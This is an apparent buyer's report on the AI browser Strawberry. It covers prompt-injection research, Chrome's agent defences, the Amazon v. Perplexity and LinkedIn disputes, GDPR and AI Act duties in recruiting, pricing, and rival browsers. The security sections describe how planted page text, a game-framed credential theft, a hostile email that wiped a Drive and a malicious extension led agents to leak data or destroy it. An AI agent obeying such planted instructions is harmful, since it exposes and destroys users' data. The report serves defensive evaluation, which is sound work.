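*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted text gets an agent to carry private data from one site to another. In each run, the agent first did a normal task on a page with private information, such as an inbox or a bank account. It then moved to a second page, such as a Reddit discussion or an online form, where the researchers had planted instructions to reveal that information. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Most of the pages were artificial, and no real user's data was at risk.

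The test paired ten kinds of private page with five kinds of hostile page. The researchers had to operate Atlas and Comet by hand, so they ran each of the 50 pairs only three times per browser. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 when using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Strawberry's default model as of February. On forms the attacker controlled completely, Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs and Comet in 28 of 30. Three runs are too few to judge any one pair, but the 150 runs are enough to show that leaks weren't rare.

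The agents did not leak data when they visited two separate pages without planted instructions. But when a private page was embedded in another site, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked data in every run without an attack. The user had asked it to summarise everything on the page and enter the summary in a text box, and its input included the embedded page.

In the same month, the security company LayerX got past agents' safeguards by presenting credential theft as part of a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) names Atlas and Comet among the affected browsers. All six tools that LayerX tested leaked data, and most vendors had not fixed the problem by 30 June, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026).

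These tests predate the models released this autumn, which may resist such tricks better. Attackers can also reach an agent through browser extensions. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that a malicious extension could manipulate Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon. The report doesn't name Strawberry, but Strawberry accepts extensions from Chrome's store and controls their permissions separately from those of companions, so strict settings for a companion don't restrict an extension. Companies should allow only the extensions their staff need.

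### Defences and what they leave open

Google's plan for Chrome combines several of the available defences. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes limits on the sites an agent can reach, a second model that checks the agent's actions, confirmations from the user, and a detector for planted instructions. Parker says the detector "cannot flag everything".

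For each task, Chrome's design sorts the relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. A separate component with no access to untrusted page content determines whether a new site is relevant. If an agent is comparing hotels, a malicious review shouldn't be able to send it to the user's bank. Google's first version had only one list, of sites where the agent could both read and act.

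Google's design is meant to keep the model from seeing embedded pages from sites that aren't on the list. About two months later, the Washington team found that Gemini did read embedded pages from other sites. This may be because the first version was simpler, or because the limits didn't apply to the summaries the researchers asked for. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also say it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious text.

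Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent that has read material from one site could send requests only to that site, and an agent that has read material from two or more could send none. This would stop most data theft between sites, but it would also stop the payroll firm's research on 200 companies once the companion had read its second website. Trail of Bits also suggests keeping the agent out of signed-in sessions as a short-term measure. That would be safer still, but it would remove Strawberry's main selling point.

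The main model in Chrome reads web pages, so a page can mislead it. Google therefore uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's request and can veto the action. The critic receives a description of the action without the raw page content, which makes it hard for a page to influence the critic directly.

The critic has less evidence of an attack when the harmful action resembles the task. If a user asks an agent to answer new emails, replying to an attacker's email fits the request, so the critic would have to detect that the reply contains a price list the sender shouldn't receive. Google tests its defences continuously with simulated attacks, but Parker gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the critic detects such attacks.

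**Approvals.** Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain banking and medical sites or signs in with a saved password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or hand the step to the user. Approval can stop an attack even after the model has been fooled, if the user reads the request. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people often missed or ignored security warnings and became less careful when prompted frequently.

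Wang and colleagues added a safeguard to BrowserOS that labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the material. The browser stops and asks the user only when the agent tries to enter that material on a different site. The safeguard cut leaks to zero in their test and made the browser about 2% to 6% slower.

However, a companion that copies finance chiefs' names from LinkedIn into a CRM moves data between sites all day. Under this scheme, the salesperson could face a prompt for every contact, much like the 70 approval cards for Attio. The labels also wouldn't stop an attack that stays on one site, like the one on Instagram.

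Narrow permissions limit what a model can do, whatever it outputs. For example, it can't send an email if the software gives it no way to send one. Trail of Bits recommends replacing broad tools with small ones, each made for a single service. The firm admits that this can take dozens of tools and makes the agent less flexible. Strawberry's built-in integrations partly follow this approach, but its companions can also operate ordinary websites.

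### A Strawberry routine that starts with an email

Strawberry says on its page about prompt injection that no general defence removes the problem, and recommends several layers of protection, including narrow access and approvals. The company says its software treats web pages, files, transcripts and tool results as untrusted data. If they contain something that looks like an instruction, the companion should flag it and continue with the user's request.

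That is the intended behavior, but Strawberry doesn't publish how often it happens, or whether a separate model checks a companion's actions, as one does in Chrome. Strawberry also said on a May 2026 security page that it "sanitized and validated" everything it sent to its AI partners. Such filtering can remove hidden text, but a planted instruction can also be an ordinary visible sentence, which is much harder to separate from legitimate content.

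Routines that start when an email arrives deserve the most caution, because an outsider writes the text that triggers them. In one of the company's examples, Strawberry suggests a routine that finds receipts in new emails, extracts the vendor and amount, saves the attachments to an accounting folder and drafts a note to the bookkeeper. Anyone who knows the address can send a false invoice, and the companion may process it before anyone sees the email. The bookkeeper then gets a note from a colleague, which may look more trustworthy than the original email.

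In an experiment reported in Cybersecurity Help's *New agentic browser attack lets emails trigger Google Drive wipe*, the security firm Straiker used an ordinary-looking email to make Comet's agent erase a user's Google Drive. The user had connected Gmail and Drive, and the attack relied on a general request to check the inbox and complete any organising tasks. A routine with equally broad instructions would issue that request automatically whenever an email arrived.

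Suppose the payroll firm has a companion that reads each new support email, looks up the customer in Attio and replies. In Trail of Bits' terms, the email is a possible injection, the Attio record is context in and the reply is context out. An attacker needs all three to steal a customer's data, and this routine has them by design. Requiring approval for each reply lets a person check it before it goes out. But the companion may have other ways to send data out, such as opening a web page, so the firm should also keep general browsing out of this routine if it can.

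The firm should disable deletion in the connected apps and give the routine a narrow task, such as drafting answers to questions about invoices. A separate Strawberry account, connected only to the support mailbox and the records the companion needs, would probably keep it out of the sales team's apps. A separate browser profile isn't enough because profiles share app connections.

If a companion saves a false phone number or payment instruction from an email to its memory, colleagues who share the companion may receive it as fact. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that browsers record where each piece of information came from. Until Strawberry keeps such a record, users should regularly check the memory of any companion that handles outside email.

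As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public outside test of Strawberry's resistance to prompt injection and no publicly disclosed flaw of this kind. The company's SOC 2 report is not a test of that resistance. Neither the Washington team nor Wang and colleagues tested Strawberry, perhaps because it is much less known than Atlas or Comet. This lack of evidence does not mean that Strawberry is safe, or that it has the same weaknesses as the browsers they tested.

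An unpublished security test of Strawberry may also exist. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents' safety features, found no documented outside testing of Comet, but Trail of Bits had audited that browser before launch and didn't publish its account until February 2026. Buyers can ask Strawberry whether anyone has audited version 1.0 and whether they can see the results.

Outside researchers can report flaws to the company, which aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. Its list of in-scope problems doesn't mention prompt injection, but the list isn't exhaustive and includes exposure of sensitive data. Social engineering is out of scope, which could leave researchers unsure whether tricking a companion counts. Google, by comparison, explicitly invites reports on Chrome's agent and pays up to $20,000 for serious breaches of its security boundaries.

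## Whether websites and the law permit the work

Website owners may object to a companion even if it resists every attack. When a companion uses a connected app such as Gmail, the service grants the access, so both the user and the service have agreed. When it operates a website through the user's signed-in session, only the user has agreed. Amazon objected to Perplexity's AI browser, and its lawsuit against Perplexity is the leading American case on AI browsers.

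### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon.com from the user's account. It takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Amazon also complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Browsers send every site a line of text describing themselves, called a user-agent string, and one that identified the agent would have let Amazon block it.

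Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept Perplexity's assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The judge reasoned that Perplexity had the users' permission but also needed Amazon's, which it didn't have.

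A three-judge appeals panel set the injunction aside on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote that the browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon, and that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the assistant is only a tool. The panel therefore concluded that it was the user who used the assistant to enter Amazon's computers.

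Two other points supported this reading. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. Amazon's interpretation could also have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity, and Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

The best precedent for Amazon was a 2016 case in which Facebook beat Power Ventures, a company that combined people's contacts from several social networks. Power kept causing promotional messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and the same appeals court held Power liable even though users had agreed to share the promotion. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers. That distinction is rather weak, and a vendor that controls its agent more closely than Perplexity did could still lose.

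The panel found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to consider whether Perplexity was authorised to. It therefore did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. It also left open other kinds of claim, such as torts (civil wrongs outside contract), and cases with different facts. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

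Amazon then asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The underlying lawsuit can continue, because the panel judged only Amazon's likelihood of winning. The panel's decision binds federal courts in nine western states, including California, and has no force in Europe.

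The ruling probably helps Strawberry, whose companions also work in a browser on the user's computer. A routine that starts at three in the morning is a slightly harder case, since the user gave the instructions days earlier and isn't watching.

The reasoning creates a risk for customers, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user also breaks its terms. LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ shows that a website can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. The same appeals court held in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. Later that year, a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

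### LinkedIn's rules on automation

LinkedIn matters more to Strawberry's customers than Amazon does. Strawberry names it as a site where companions work within the user's session, and both the sales and recruiting examples depend on it.

A late 2024 version of LinkedIn's user agreement, filed with California's attorney general, prohibits members from using "bots or other unauthorized automated methods" to access the site, download contacts or send messages. A separate clause bans software that copies profiles, such as browser add-ons. Members also may not bypass limits on how many search results or profiles they can see. LinkedIn can allow exceptions in writing.

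LinkedIn's current user agreement is dated 3 November 2025. ConductAtlas' *LinkedIn User Agreement*, a page that monitors the document, had recorded no change by 21 October 2026. The page quotes LinkedIn's right to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a member who breaks the agreement. The bans on bots and copying almost certainly remain, but a company planning to use a companion on LinkedIn should read the current wording.

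On a plain reading, these rules cover much of what the payroll firm wants. A companion that opens 200 finance chiefs' profiles accesses LinkedIn by an automated method, and when it puts their names and job titles in a spreadsheet, it copies profile data. The salesperson's permission doesn't change that. Working slowly would make the companion harder to detect, but both clauses would still apply. Drafting a message in Strawberry for the salesperson to paste into LinkedIn by hand is much safer, because no software operates the site.

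LinkedIn enforces its rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026) reports that, according to the product chief, the company had stopped "billions" of automation attempts in a couple of months. Those were largely mass posting, so the number is little evidence of the risk of quietly reading profiles. But high activity alone can trigger a penalty. eMarketing Association's *LinkedIn’s Existential Crisis* (2026) quotes a notice that suspended an account for 72 hours because of "abnormally high levels of activity" and warned of an indefinite restriction if the activity continued.

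For a recruiter, even three days without LinkedIn can be expensive, and a permanent ban could mean losing a network built over ten years. The payroll firm can reduce the risk by having the companion use company websites and public registers first. The salesperson can then personally look up the remaining prospects on LinkedIn. If the firm needs LinkedIn data in bulk, it should ask LinkedIn which of its paid products or approved partners allow that.

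### Who bears the risk

Strawberry's business terms put nearly all of this risk on the customer, who must comply with every website's rules, including restrictions on AI-driven access. The terms also forbid customers to collect data in breach of a site's terms or to use the browser to get around bot detection and rate limits. A sales team that follows Strawberry's suggestion to use companions on LinkedIn may therefore break both companies' rules and could lose both accounts.

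If a third party sues over something a companion did, the customer must defend Strawberry and cover its losses. This also applies when the companion was responding to content it encountered, so the customer could have to pay after a successful prompt injection. In return, Strawberry defends paying customers against claims that the service itself infringes someone's intellectual property.

The terms also cap each side's total liability at the previous twelve months' fees, which is $240 for a customer paying $20 a month. A customer on a free trial could recover at most $50. Mandatory local law may entitle European customers to more, but no clause provides compensation if LinkedIn suspends a recruiter's account.

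### Collecting candidates' details in Europe

Suppose the payroll firm is in Stockholm and wants to hire a salesperson. Its recruiter asks a companion to find 60 people who have sold payroll software. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use their data. Strawberry is the processor, which handles the data on the firm's behalf. Most duties towards the 60 people therefore fall on the firm.

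The GDPR applies to public profiles too. The firm needs a legal basis for collecting them, usually its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of the people concerned. Looking for relevant work experience on a professional network is fairly easy to justify, but searching candidates' private social media for signs of illness or political views is not. The GDPR gives information about health and political views special protection. The firm should collect only what it needs for the vacancy and decide when to delete it.

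Companions make the duty to notify people the easiest one to overlook. When a company gets personal data from somewhere other than the person, Article 14 requires it to tell that person what it holds, why, and where the data came from. It must do this within a month, or in its first message to them if that comes sooner. The company is exempt if notifying people would take disproportionate effort, but this exception is hard to rely on when it has each candidate's contact details.

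If the recruiter writes to ten of the 60, the other 50 still have a right to know. A routine that adds 60 names every Tuesday would create more than 3,000 such duties a year. A short list and prompt deletion are better than a large "talent pool" that nobody uses. The same rules protect the finance chiefs on the firm's sales list, because a business contact's name and job title are also personal data.

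### Finding people and scoring them

The law is much stricter when software judges candidates. Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards that include the right to have a person review the decision.

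A decision may still count as automated even if a person signs off on it at the end. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Suppose 200 people apply to the payroll firm and a companion ranks them. If the recruiter reads only the top ten applications, the companion has in effect rejected the other 190. Strawberry requires a qualified professional to review employment decisions, which helps, but the reviewer has to look at some of the rejected applications and be free to overrule the ranking.

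The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, classes systems intended for recruitment or selection as high-risk. These include systems for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A system that does only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, but never if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work.

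| What the companion does | GDPR's limit on automated decisions | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the website of a candidate the recruiter has named | Doesn't apply | Very unlikely |
| Lists everyone whose profile mentions a required licence | Probably doesn't apply | Unclear |
| Scores or ranks candidates by suitability | Applies if the recruiter relies heavily on the result | Yes |
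| Rejects applicants without review | Applies | Yes |

Much of recruiters' work with Strawberry probably falls in the second row. Searching for people with a licence applies a factual filter, but asking for "the 20 best people for this job" requires the companion to evaluate them, even if it returns names without scores. Recruiters would be safer giving the companion factual criteria and judging the candidates themselves.

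Employers that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. They must tell candidates they are using it, and a rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The provider, normally the system's developer, has heavier duties, such as managing risks, writing technical documentation and assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

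Under the Act, an employer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's responsibilities, even if it does so by accident. Strawberry forbids customers from turning its service into a high-risk system without prior written agreement. A recruiter who writes a skill called "Score these applicants from 1 to 10" could therefore breach the contract and make the employer responsible for documentation it can't write, because it didn't build the browser or the model.

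These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, which already applies in full, or the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, which has been in force since February 2025. Because of that ban, an employer that records job interviews should not ask a companion which candidate sounded nervous.

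### Consent to recording a call

The rules on recording a call without telling the other participants differ greatly between Sweden and California, Strawberry's two home jurisdictions.

In Sweden, a person can secretly record a conversation they take part in without committing a crime. The offence of unlawful eavesdropping covers conversations the person recording takes no part in, so a salesperson who leaves a laptop recording in a meeting room after stepping out could be breaking the law. A customer's recorded voice is also personal data. Under the GDPR, the company needs a legal basis for the recording, which need not be consent, and must tell the customer about it at the time. A secret recording can therefore be lawful under Swedish criminal law and still put the employer in breach of data protection rules.

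California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it. A call counts as confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is recording it. Breaking this rule is a crime, and the injured person can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater.

California's rule may also apply to callers outside the state. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court applied it to a brokerage whose Georgia office had recorded calls with Californian clients, although Georgia allowed recording with one party's consent. A salesperson in Stockholm who records a customer in San Francisco could face the same argument. The safest habit is to ask everyone for consent before pressing "Start meeting", repeat the question once recording starts so that the transcript contains the answers, and ask again when someone joins late.

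## Prices and the fate of competing browsers

Strawberry sells AI work in credits, through plans priced from $20 to $250 a month, but appears never to have published how many credits a real job uses. A sales manager therefore can't tell from a plan's price whether it covers one list of 200 companies or ten such lists.

### What uses credits

Ordinary browsing is free. Strawberry can charge credits whenever a companion responds, even for a short chat reply, because each reply requires a call to an AI model. The charge depends on the number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Long prompts, attached files, many open tabs and advanced models make a reply more expensive. Agent runs and web research usually cost more than chat, presumably because the model has to read a new page after almost every action.

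| Plan | August 2026 | November 2026 | Cost per credit in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2,000 credits a month | 500 credits a month | None |
| Intern | $20 for 8,000 | $20 for 6,000 | 0.33 cents |
| Part-Time | $100 for 30,000 | $85 for 25,000 | 0.34 cents |
| Full-Time | $250 for 75,000 | $250 for 75,000 | 0.33 cents |
| Extra credits | $10 per 1,000 | $10 per 1,000 | 1 cent |

Plan credits cost about a third of a cent each, with no discount on larger plans. Extra credits cost three times as much, but they roll over, while unused plan credits expire each month. Extra credits suit an occasional busy month, but a customer on the $20 plan who regularly uses more than 12,500 credits would pay less on the $85 plan. At 12,500 credits, the 6,500 extra credits would cost $65, bringing the total to $85.

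Small customers bore nearly all of the autumn's price increase. Strawberry cut the free allowance by three-quarters and the $20 plan's by a quarter, which raised the price of a credit on that plan by a third. The two larger plans cost almost the same per credit as before.

A credit may cover more work than it did in the spring, though. When Strawberry released its new agent in May, it claimed a 70% reduction in credit use across chats. The old agent clicked through search results page by page, while the new one could write code to collect them all at once. If a customer's jobs used 70% fewer credits, 6,000 credits would now cover as much work as 20,000 did before, and the free plan's 500 would cover as much as about 1,670 did. The $20 plan would be a much better deal than in early May, and the free plan a slightly worse one. But the company didn't say which chats it had compared. In the same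 update, it fixed a bug that had consumed credits without recording the usage, and said it had credited the affected users.

In May, Strawberry advertised 30,000 credits as enough to delegate 15 to 20 hours of work a week, and compared 75,000 credits to a full-time employee. It now tells customers in its documentation that a credit allowance doesn't guarantee any number of hours, but on its pricing page it compares the same 75,000 credits, at the same price, to "a few new hires".

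### Working out the cost of a job

The company's two published receipts can't be used to estimate the cost per job, because neither job ran in a companion. In November 2025, Strawberry began showing credit estimates before a task started, but its current help pages on credits only explain how to check usage afterwards.

Strawberry's *What are AI credits* recommends testing with a representative task, and the payroll firm's trial on ten companies would be a good one. The salesperson can read the credits used in the chat's content panel and multiply by 20 to estimate the total for the full list. If the trial takes 300 credits, the full list would take about 6,000, which is the whole monthly allowance of the $20 plan, or ten cents per company. If the trial takes 900, the full list would take about 18,000. Buying the other 12,000 credits on top of the $20 plan would bring the bill to $140, so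 the $85 plan would be cheaper.

The free plan's 500 credits might cover such a trial, but the plan's curated models may use credits at a different rate from the model the firm later chooses. A free trial may also be too small to show how a companion handles a long list, since companions on the free plan might first do a small sample of a large task, according to the July 2026 version of Strawberry's *Credit troubleshooting*.

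For many jobs, the salesperson's time will cost more than the credits. At $40 an hour, half an hour of checking costs as much as a month of the Intern plan. Strawberry also warns that a cheap run isn't efficient if it needs two hours of repair.

Routines that start with an email are harder to budget for, because how often they run depends on how many emails outsiders send. A support mailbox that receives 50 emails a day would start about 1,000 runs in a month of 20 working days. Even at ten credits each, those runs would use 10,000 credits.

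### Who pays in a team

When a user belongs to a team, Strawberry uses the team's credits first. If those run out, it can automatically use the employee's personal credits, including those from a paid plan or a top-up but not the free personal allowance. Employees who bought credits for their own projects could therefore end up paying for their employer's work.

Freelancers can make the opposite mistake. A recruiter who belongs to two clients' teams chooses one as the paying account, and that choice applies to all future work. Opening the other team's settings doesn't change it. One client may pay for the other's search if the recruiter forgets to switch.

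Strawberry no longer bills teams automatically for extra usage. In May, it charged $10 per 1,000 credits of overage, and by July it had set the default overage limit for new teams to zero. When a team's credits run out, work now pauses until more become available, which can leave a large job half finished. Short-term rate limits can also hold up work while a team still has monthly credits, although extra credits can keep it going.

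All plans also let users connect ChatGPT "for more usage". Customers who do so pay OpenAI, which sells a competing agent, for part of the AI work.

### Why Atlas and Arc closed

A team that relies on a small company's browser also has to consider whether the browser will last. OpenAI closed its Atlas browser within ten months of launch. *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) described the launch on 21 October 2025 as an attempt to make ChatGPT the starting point for everything from search and shopping to email. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* announced the browser for free and paying Mac users, with a beta for businesses.

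On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working a month later. TMTPost's Chinese article *OpenAI都撤了，AI浏览器只剩一条窄路* ("Even OpenAI has pulled out, and AI browsers have only one narrow path left") confirms that Atlas closed on 9 August.

OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* attributes Atlas's closure to moving the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, linked the closure to a wider effort to cut side projects and build one desktop "super app". Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, argued that OpenAI was changing its strategy rather than leaving the browser market. The company's notice gives no user numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much weak demand contributed.

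Arc is due to close on 22 December 2026. Its maker, The Browser Company, had already stopped developing it to concentrate on an AI browser called Dia. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Pour one out for Arc* that Arc had since received only security updates and bug fixes. The Browser Company explains in *A farewell to Arc* that keeping a browser secure takes constant work, that this work is increasing "in the age of AI", and that its engineers will now do it for Dia.

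Arc's closure is better evidence of how much work it takes to maintain a browser than of weak demand for AI browsers, since its maker is asking Arc users to move to an AI browser. Nearly 40 people signed the farewell, and their company still chose not to keep two browsers secure. Strawberry has only one browser to maintain, but its team photograph shows ten people.

Arc had some influence on Strawberry. On Product Hunt in April 2025, Strawberry's team called Arc its main browser and joked that, because Arc's development was stopping, "maybe we should just build our own?"

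Atlas users had about 30 days to leave and had to export their bookmarks themselves. Arc users got two months and a tool that moves their data to Dia. If a company that depends on Strawberry had to leave, it would need to replace more than bookmarks, because its skills, memories and routines contain its working methods. It should keep copies of those elsewhere and avoid buying a large stock of extra credits.

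### The case for office work

Polar competes directly with Strawberry, and paid plans for both browsers start at $20 a month. Polar's chief executive, Kevin Jiang, previously worked on Perplexity's Comet browser. On 29 July 2026, Polar announced a $5.7 million seed round led by the investment firm Madrona, according to TechRepublic's *Polar AI Browser Launches With a New Model for Workplace Automation*. Polar's *The AI browser that actually does work for you* advertises a browser that does research, recruiting, sales and operations work in the user's own accounts and runs workflows on a schedule.

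InternetUA's *Хід проти течії. Колишній розробник Perplexity випустив ШІ-браузер для складних завдань* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, presents Jiang's argument about the first AI browsers. Jiang thinks they tried to change how people search by default, which didn't last. Consumers don't book flights or place orders every day or week, so they had little reason to switch browsers. Jiang believes browser agents are really useful for knowledge work.

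The difference in time saved supports this view. If an agent saves ten minutes per flight booking, a consumer who books five flights a year saves 50 minutes. A recruiter who saves half an hour each working day saves 110 hours over a 220-day working year, and the employer pays for that time.

Strawberry has moved in the same direction. In April 2025 the team called its browser a "consumer product". Its funding announcement that October, which Startups Magazine carried, was aimed at freelancers, startups and small businesses. Strawberry now says the browser is built for "operators who run a business", though it still sells personal plans as well as team plans.

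Atlas doesn't prove the argument, though. OpenAI offered it to businesses from the first day, so it didn't fail only with consumers. Perhaps people in offices don't want to change browsers either. MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser* quotes OpenAI as saying that Atlas users "took a leap of faith on a new browser".

Polar's experience supports that doubt. Its makers say most users keep another main browser and open Polar only to automate tasks. If Strawberry's customers do the same, they have to log in to their websites a second time and remember to leave Strawberry open for routines. That may be worth the trouble for a weekly list of sales leads, but it weakens the idea that the companion works where the employee already works.

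Polar's funding shows that some investors accept Jiang's argument, but not that customers are paying for the product. A chart on Polar's home page gives it 98.0 on a benchmark and the next product 75.5. That chart warrants as much caution as Strawberry's retracted score of 99.2.

### The large AI companies want the same work

OpenAI kept the agent when it closed its Atlas browser. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026) reports that the new ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser and can carry out tasks. OpenAI also offers an extension for people who want to stay in Chrome.

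On 27 August 2026, Anthropic added a browser to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude now has its own browser* that it opens in a side panel when a request needs the web and is on by default for paying users. Anthropic wrote that many web tasks need a browser, but not the user's own.

For now, some of these tools can do less than Strawberry with a user's accounts. Cowork's browser can't access email or other accounts unless the user enters the logins by hand, so it is mainly useful for public information. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers and, at launch, couldn't sign in to websites or make payments. Both browsers could look up the payroll firm's 200 companies on their public websites but couldn't easily check LinkedIn through the salesperson's session.

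This gap is already narrowing. OpenAI lists support for account logins among the features of its desktop app, where available, and Anthropic's Chrome extension works in the browser where the user has already logged in. Strawberry can't count on signed-in sessions to set it apart for long.

The large companies' interest supports the claim that office work is a good market for browser agents. It also makes that market harder for a small company, because many employers already pay for ChatGPT or Claude and can try the new functions without buying another product. Strawberry also has to make money on its credits after paying for the models it uses, some of which come from these competitors.

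Rivals limit usage too. Anthropic warns that work in its Chrome extension uses more of a plan's limit than ordinary chat. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* says customers who reach their plan's limit can buy credits for further work. A buyer could run the same ten-company trial in each product and compare the cost per correct row.

Stanciuc placed Strawberry between chatbots and personal assistants such as Meta's Muse. Three days after the release of version 1.0, Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Agentische KI ist die Chance des Jahrhunderts* reported that Maddock wanted to compete with Muse and with OpenClaw, the agent software that the ClawBench researchers first used. Muse is less obviously a rival for the payroll firm's work, because a personal assistant serves one person and the firm wants a process its whole sales team can use.

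### Does sharing set Strawberry apart?

Maddock's response to competition from the large AI companies is that expertise with Claude stays on one person's laptop, while a shared companion makes it available to the team. This is a real problem, because the payroll firm may lose its method for getting good results when the salesperson who knows it leaves.

But rivals also offer sharing. In its comparison with ChatGPT, Strawberry acknowledges that ChatGPT lets colleagues share GPTs (customised versions of the chatbot) and projects, but says the difference is that memory stays with each person's account. Since 2024, Claude's Team plan has also let colleagues share projects, including their instructions and reference files. Maddock's remark describes the way many people use Claude more accurately than it describes what Claude allows.

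Shared memory is therefore the narrower advantage. It would save new colleagues from explaining the firm's customers and preferences again, but it also spreads mistakes, so some teams may prefer to share only reviewed instructions.

Competitors could probably copy the feature. Customers could also move their methods to another product, because skills and instructions are mostly ordinary text that another agent can read. The payroll firm could paste its research skill into ChatGPT or Claude and have much of the process working that afternoon, though it would still need to reconnect its apps and test the results. This makes Strawberry less risky to try, but also easier for customers to leave.

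### What Strawberry hasn't disclosed

Strawberry appears not to have published its revenue, its number of paying users or the share of customers who stay. Its beta had room for 10,000 users, but that number doesn't show how many used the browser every week or paid for it. The testimonials show that some people at real companies have used it, but not whether their employers bought subscriptions.

There also appears to be no public report of new funding since the $6 million round in 2025. The company may have raised money without announcing it, or it may not have needed to raise any. If ten employees cost $1.5 million a year, Strawberry would need 6,250 customers on the $20 plan to cover them, before paying for any AI models. It would need fewer if many chose the larger plans.

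The smaller free allowance could mean that free users had become expensive, or that enough people were willing to pay. Retention would be the most useful figure for a buyer, since it would show whether teams still used their companions after the first few months. A company considering a large rollout can ask Strawberry for that figure and for how many months its cash would last.
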